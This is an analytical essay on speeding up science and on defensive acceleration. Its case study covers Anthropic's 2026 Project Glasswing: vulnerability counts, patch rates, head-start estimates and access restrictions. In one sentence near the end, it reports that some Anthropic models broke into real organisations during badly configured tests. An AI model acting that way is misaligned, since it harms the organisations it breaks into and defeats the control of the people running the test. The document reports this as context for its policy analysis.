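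The model also treats all capabilities as equally important. Faster science gives small groups more ways to attack, even as it improves the ratio. After forty years, small groups would have about 1.5 times as many capabilities as large organisations had at the start if growth were 2 per cent, and 2.2 times as many if it were 4 per cent. If a single attack without a good defence could cause a catastrophe, whether such an attack exists may matter more than the ratio. However fast science moves, large organisations have the same *T* years to prepare for each attack, which may be too little time if they have to install equipment in millions of buildings.

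A better argument for speed is that it could shorten the dangerous period. Suppose a safeguard needs ten years of research after the hazard arrives, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in each of those years. Doing all research twice as fast would cut the gap between hazard and safeguard to five years, and the total risk of catastrophe from 40 per cent to 23 per cent. But if the ten years are spent installing the safeguard, faster research will bring the hazard forward and leave the gap at ten years.

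Clancy finds some support for this argument in a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. He calculates from the subject specialists' forecasts that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity is about 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, falling to 0.13 per cent between 2050 and 2100. The specialists therefore expected the danger to decline, but their forecasts do not show whether they thought science would be the cause.

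Clancy's results on extinction count against speeding up science. Bringing the dangerous period forward by a year adds a year of risk, unless better science also makes the later years safer. In his model, there is about a 2 per cent chance each year that something like transformative AI ends the period, so it lasts about fifty years on average. To make up for the extra year, science would have to reduce the risk in each of the other years by about 2 per cent. He estimates that a year of scientific progress reduces ordinary death rates by only about 0.26 per cent.

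Whether the benefits of faster science are worth this extra risk depends on whose forecasts are right. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high as those of the tournament's *superforecasters*, who have a good record of predicting shorter-term events. On the specialists' figures, the risk outweighs the benefits if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of life at today's level, whereas on the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth at least 20,000 such years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

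His opening example shows why speeding up science in general can have the opposite effect from speeding up well-chosen parts of it. A donor makes academic biology more productive, so new biological weapons arrive sooner. The defence would have come from AI companies, whose work the donor has not affected, so the exposure gap is longer.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. His examples include better cybersecurity, cleaner indoor air and early detection of epidemics. He prefers defences that people can use without relying on a powerful central authority, because he fears such an authority could itself become a danger.

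Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first international AI safety summit, called the idea "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin. Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator that Clifford co-founded, launched a programme based on it. Start-ups are a sensible way to produce defences that someone will buy, such as security software, but they are less suitable for defences that mainly protect people other than the buyer, unless a government or charity pays.

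*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that defence would have to succeed in every relevant domain, and that threats of retaliation cannot make up for a missing defence. Such threats would do little to deter a suicidal terrorist, so society would have to block the attack itself. The paper also argues that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If there were ten domains, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of an adequate defence, the chance of protection in all ten would be only about 35 per cent.

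This is a convincing objection to relying on defence alone, but partial defence is still worth having. If ten kinds of attack each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, good defences against eight of them would reduce the total risk from almost 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. That would still be too high to tolerate for long, so governance would have to deal with the remaining two.

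Buterin also wants to combine defence with legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and with a way to impose a "soft pause" through computer hardware, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). Such a pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly proposes an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development if governments decide to.

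They differ most about how long a stop should last. Buterin has in mind a year or two at a critical moment, which could be enough to finish and deploy defences that are already well advanced. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for development to stay halted until researchers have good reason to think it can resume safely, which it says might take decades. It also says that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. A halt that long would require many governments to monitor computing and keep cooperating through changes of leadership, which is the sort of governance that defensive acceleration is partly meant to avoid.

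## A case from 2026: giving defenders a dangerous AI capability first

When defenders need a dangerous technology to protect themselves against it, its developer can give them access first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model very good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that attackers can use to break into computers.

Attackers and defenders look for software vulnerabilities in much the same way. An attacker who finds one can use it to break in, while a defender can write a *patch* to fix it. A more capable model therefore helps both sides, but its developer can decide which side gets it first.

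Let *L* be the head start, the time between defenders getting the model and someone hostile getting one as good. Let *D* be the time it takes to find a particular flaw, confirm it, write a patch and install the patch on the computers at risk. The defenders win the race for that flaw if

*D* < *L*.

Attackers can still find a flaw that defenders have found but not patched. Defenders also face thousands of flaws at once, and a programmer can patch only a few at a time.

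### Who had access and what they found

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. According to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and did not plan to make the model generally available.

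In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners searched their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in these two grades. Anthropic withheld most of the details to keep them from attackers, so outsiders cannot check the total. Mozilla's result is more informative because it includes repairs. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser,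 over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

Anthropic itself used the model to search more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on such software, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were of high or critical severity. If the rest are similar, the model had found almost 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The wolfSSL maintainers have patched it.

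The share confirmed is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but it is less useful for judging how many repairs were needed, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The model also tends to overrate severity. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

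### How many flaws maintainers patched

Anthropic published two sets of figures for 22 May. Its online dashboard, which the security group Openwall (2026) quoted the next day, covered vulnerabilities of every severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. The progress report covered only high and critical vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic had reported 530 and maintainers had patched 75. The two sets are consistent, and in both, maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported vulnerabilities.

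Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Anthropic might also have missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. Finally, maintainers had too much work, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The later figures let us test the first reason. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November and by then was also counting findings from other Claude models.

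| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By 20 August, maintainers had had at least 90 days to deal with every flaw reported by 22 May. Garrity noted in early September that the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 26 per cent of the original 1,596, so the 90-day window explains little of the shortfall.

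Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of known patches grew by about three a day and the number of reported flaws by about 21. At three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already waiting. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the reports are mistaken and need no patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check.

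There were too few people to do the work at every step. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports they received. The Linux Foundation, one of the launch partners, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that open-source maintainers had never been under more stress, partly because of the growing number of bug reports, many of them written by AI.

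Organisations with their own programmers made far more known patches, even with a less capable model. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that lets companies search their own code with that model. Within three weeks, customers had used the model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws.

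There is some outside evidence of a wider effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations made public each month. It found about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release (*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos*, 2026). Organisations usually publish a flaw along with its patch, so the increase suggests that they were fixing many more flaws than before. But other AI models were improving at the same time, and the count does not show how much of the increase came from Glasswing.

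### How long the head start was

The head start over other leading companies was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview and slightly better on some measures, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*.

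Defenders may have kept their advantage after GPT-5.5's release, because it is a *closed* model. Users can reach it only through its developer, who can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot take it back. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the hazard will arrive no later than the release of an equally capable open-weight model. It could arrive sooner if someone steals a closed model or a hostile government builds one in secret.

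Several measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give a rough value for *L*. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average in general ability since January. For cyber ability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6–7 months. Adding these lags to 7 April gives the following dates.

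| Measurement | Lag | When an open-weight model would equal Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber | 4 to 7 months | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 months | Early October to early November 2026 |
| AISI, 2025 models, cyber | 6 to 10 months | Early October 2026 to early February 2027 |

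These dates are based on the assumption that open-weight developers can match a large jump in ability as quickly as they matched smaller ones. AISI warns against assuming this. It describes the advances in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023, and it measured the lag using earlier models.

Tests from the summer suggest that the shortest estimate was wrong. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of the model by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt. But it failed at the hardest goal in all 41 tests based on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, whereas the most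 capable closed models succeeded in 20 of them on average. The closed models' protections were switched off for the tests, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what the public could do with each model.

In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before the finding was mid-March to mid-April, close to when Glasswing began. So defenders probably had a head start of at least six months over open-weight models, and it may have been ending by the autumn.

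Anthropic gave a less precise forecast in June, when it said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and reports that the April models prompted international warnings about the changing danger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

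### Could patches arrive in time?

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, according to Anthropic's May report. This average excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so it understates how long maintainers took.

Users then have to install the patch. ActiveState, which sells services for managing open-source software, writes that organisations take more than 60 days on average to deal with a critical vulnerability. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, so its figure is best treated as a rough guide.

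If a maintainer needs two weeks and users another 60 days, *D* is about two and a half months from the time of the report. If the maintainer takes 90 days, *D* is about five months. Two and a half months is shorter than any of the estimated head starts, and five months is shorter than a six-month head start. Defenders could therefore finish in time if Anthropic reported the flaw promptly.

Defenders could not fix most of the flaws in time. Almost seven months after the launch, Anthropic had reported only about 13 per cent of the possible vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for fewer than 2 per cent. Many of the others may be duplicates or mistakes. For any that are real, the wait for review counts towards *D*, and some had already waited longer than the head start was likely to last.

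A patch can also help attackers, because open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

This makes the last step of *D* more urgent. An attacker no longer needs a model that can discover the flaw, because the patch reveals most of it. Finding flaws first protects people very little if updates take weeks to reach them. Sending updates out faster and installing them automatically would help regardless of who found the flaw.

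Anthropic took a similar view in its May report, writing that progress in software security had depended on finding vulnerabilities but now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The capability was ready in April, but seven months later much of the protection it made possible had not reached anyone.

### Figures that outsiders cannot check

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something seemed wrong with the data. He called it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and in effect asked people to trust the company. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

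AISI's results partly support him on the last point, since GPT-5.5 was about as good by late April. But AISI also found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were a large advance on earlier models. If ordinary models had been as capable all along, early access to Mythos would have given defenders no head start.

Secrecy is harder to avoid, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger. For each flaw, it publishes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the full description, and releases the description later. Anyone can then recalculate the code to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Until the description is released, however, the hash does not show whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

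VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger on 2 November, but the dashboard showed 629 patches that day. The ledger's entries also included 1,654 duplicates. VulnCheck had separately found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so the ledger may well be incomplete. The number of patches remains uncertain until Anthropic explains the difference between the two counts, but even 629 is small compared with the number of flaws reported.

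VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. That is possible, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had patched the flaws in time. The 442 probably leave out most of the flaws the partners found in their own products.

### What curl's maintainer found

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of devices. Mythos initially reported five vulnerabilities in it. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a confirmed vulnerability.

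By November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 published reports, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still awaiting assessment. Only about a quarter of the assessed reports described real vulnerabilities, compared with the 94.2 per cent that outside firms had confirmed across all the projects they reviewed.

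Curl may be unusual, because it is well maintained and many experts have already searched it thoroughly, leaving fewer serious flaws to find. The outside firms may also not have reviewed these reports. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves, and Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. This avoids Anthropic's shortage of reviewers but gives maintainers more work. If two reports in three are wrong and each takes an hour to check, a maintainer spends three hours checking reports for every real flaw before starting on the patch.

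### Defenders who were left out

Restricting a model can harm the defenders who do not get it. By June about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital outside the programme could benefit when Microsoft or an open-source maintainer fixed a flaw, but it could not use Mythos to search for flaws in software written only for that hospital.

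Open-weight models can fill part of this gap. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

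The two arguments apply at different times. While patches are scarce and updates are slow, an open release would give attackers a new ability before most defenders could respond. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, withholding the closed model from ordinary defenders does little to stop attackers and leaves those defenders worse equipped.

Wider access also means more chances for misuse. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting someone hostile use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 5 per cent, and with 200 it is about 18 per cent. Anthropic can cut off access if it notices, which makes a lapse much less serious than the theft of the model.

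In August Anthropic tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct use of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the user only a result, such as a suggested patch. Because users cannot ask the model to write an attack, protection depends less on their good intentions. Someone could still use a list of flaws to attack other people's software, so these products also need a reliable way to check who owns the code.

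Anthropic also announced $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, compared with $4 million in direct donations earlier. The credits can pay for writing and testing patches, but they do not directly pay maintainers for their time, which seems to be the scarcest resource, judging by Anthropic's own figures.

### Relying on one company's choice

OpenAI also limits who can use its strongest cyber capabilities. According to Axios, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers had access to the full capabilities. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen some of the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Defenders therefore depend on decisions about access that OpenAI can change and they cannot control.

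Anthropic's original decision not to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April was voluntary, and it gave defenders extra time. The company also published enough figures for critics to show how slowly the repairs were going. These are good reasons to think the decision was responsible, even though Anthropic benefits from the publicity and sells security products based on the same models.

But vetting a model's users does not prevent failures by its developer. Anthropic decided who was trustworthy enough to use the model, but some of its own models, including Mythos 5, broke into real organisations during badly configured tests that year.

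Anthropic's choice did not bind other developers either. OpenAI had an equally capable model within about two weeks and kept it closed, but Glasswing did not require it to. The head start lasts only until one capable developer publishes a model's weights, so its length depends on the least cautious developer. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones.
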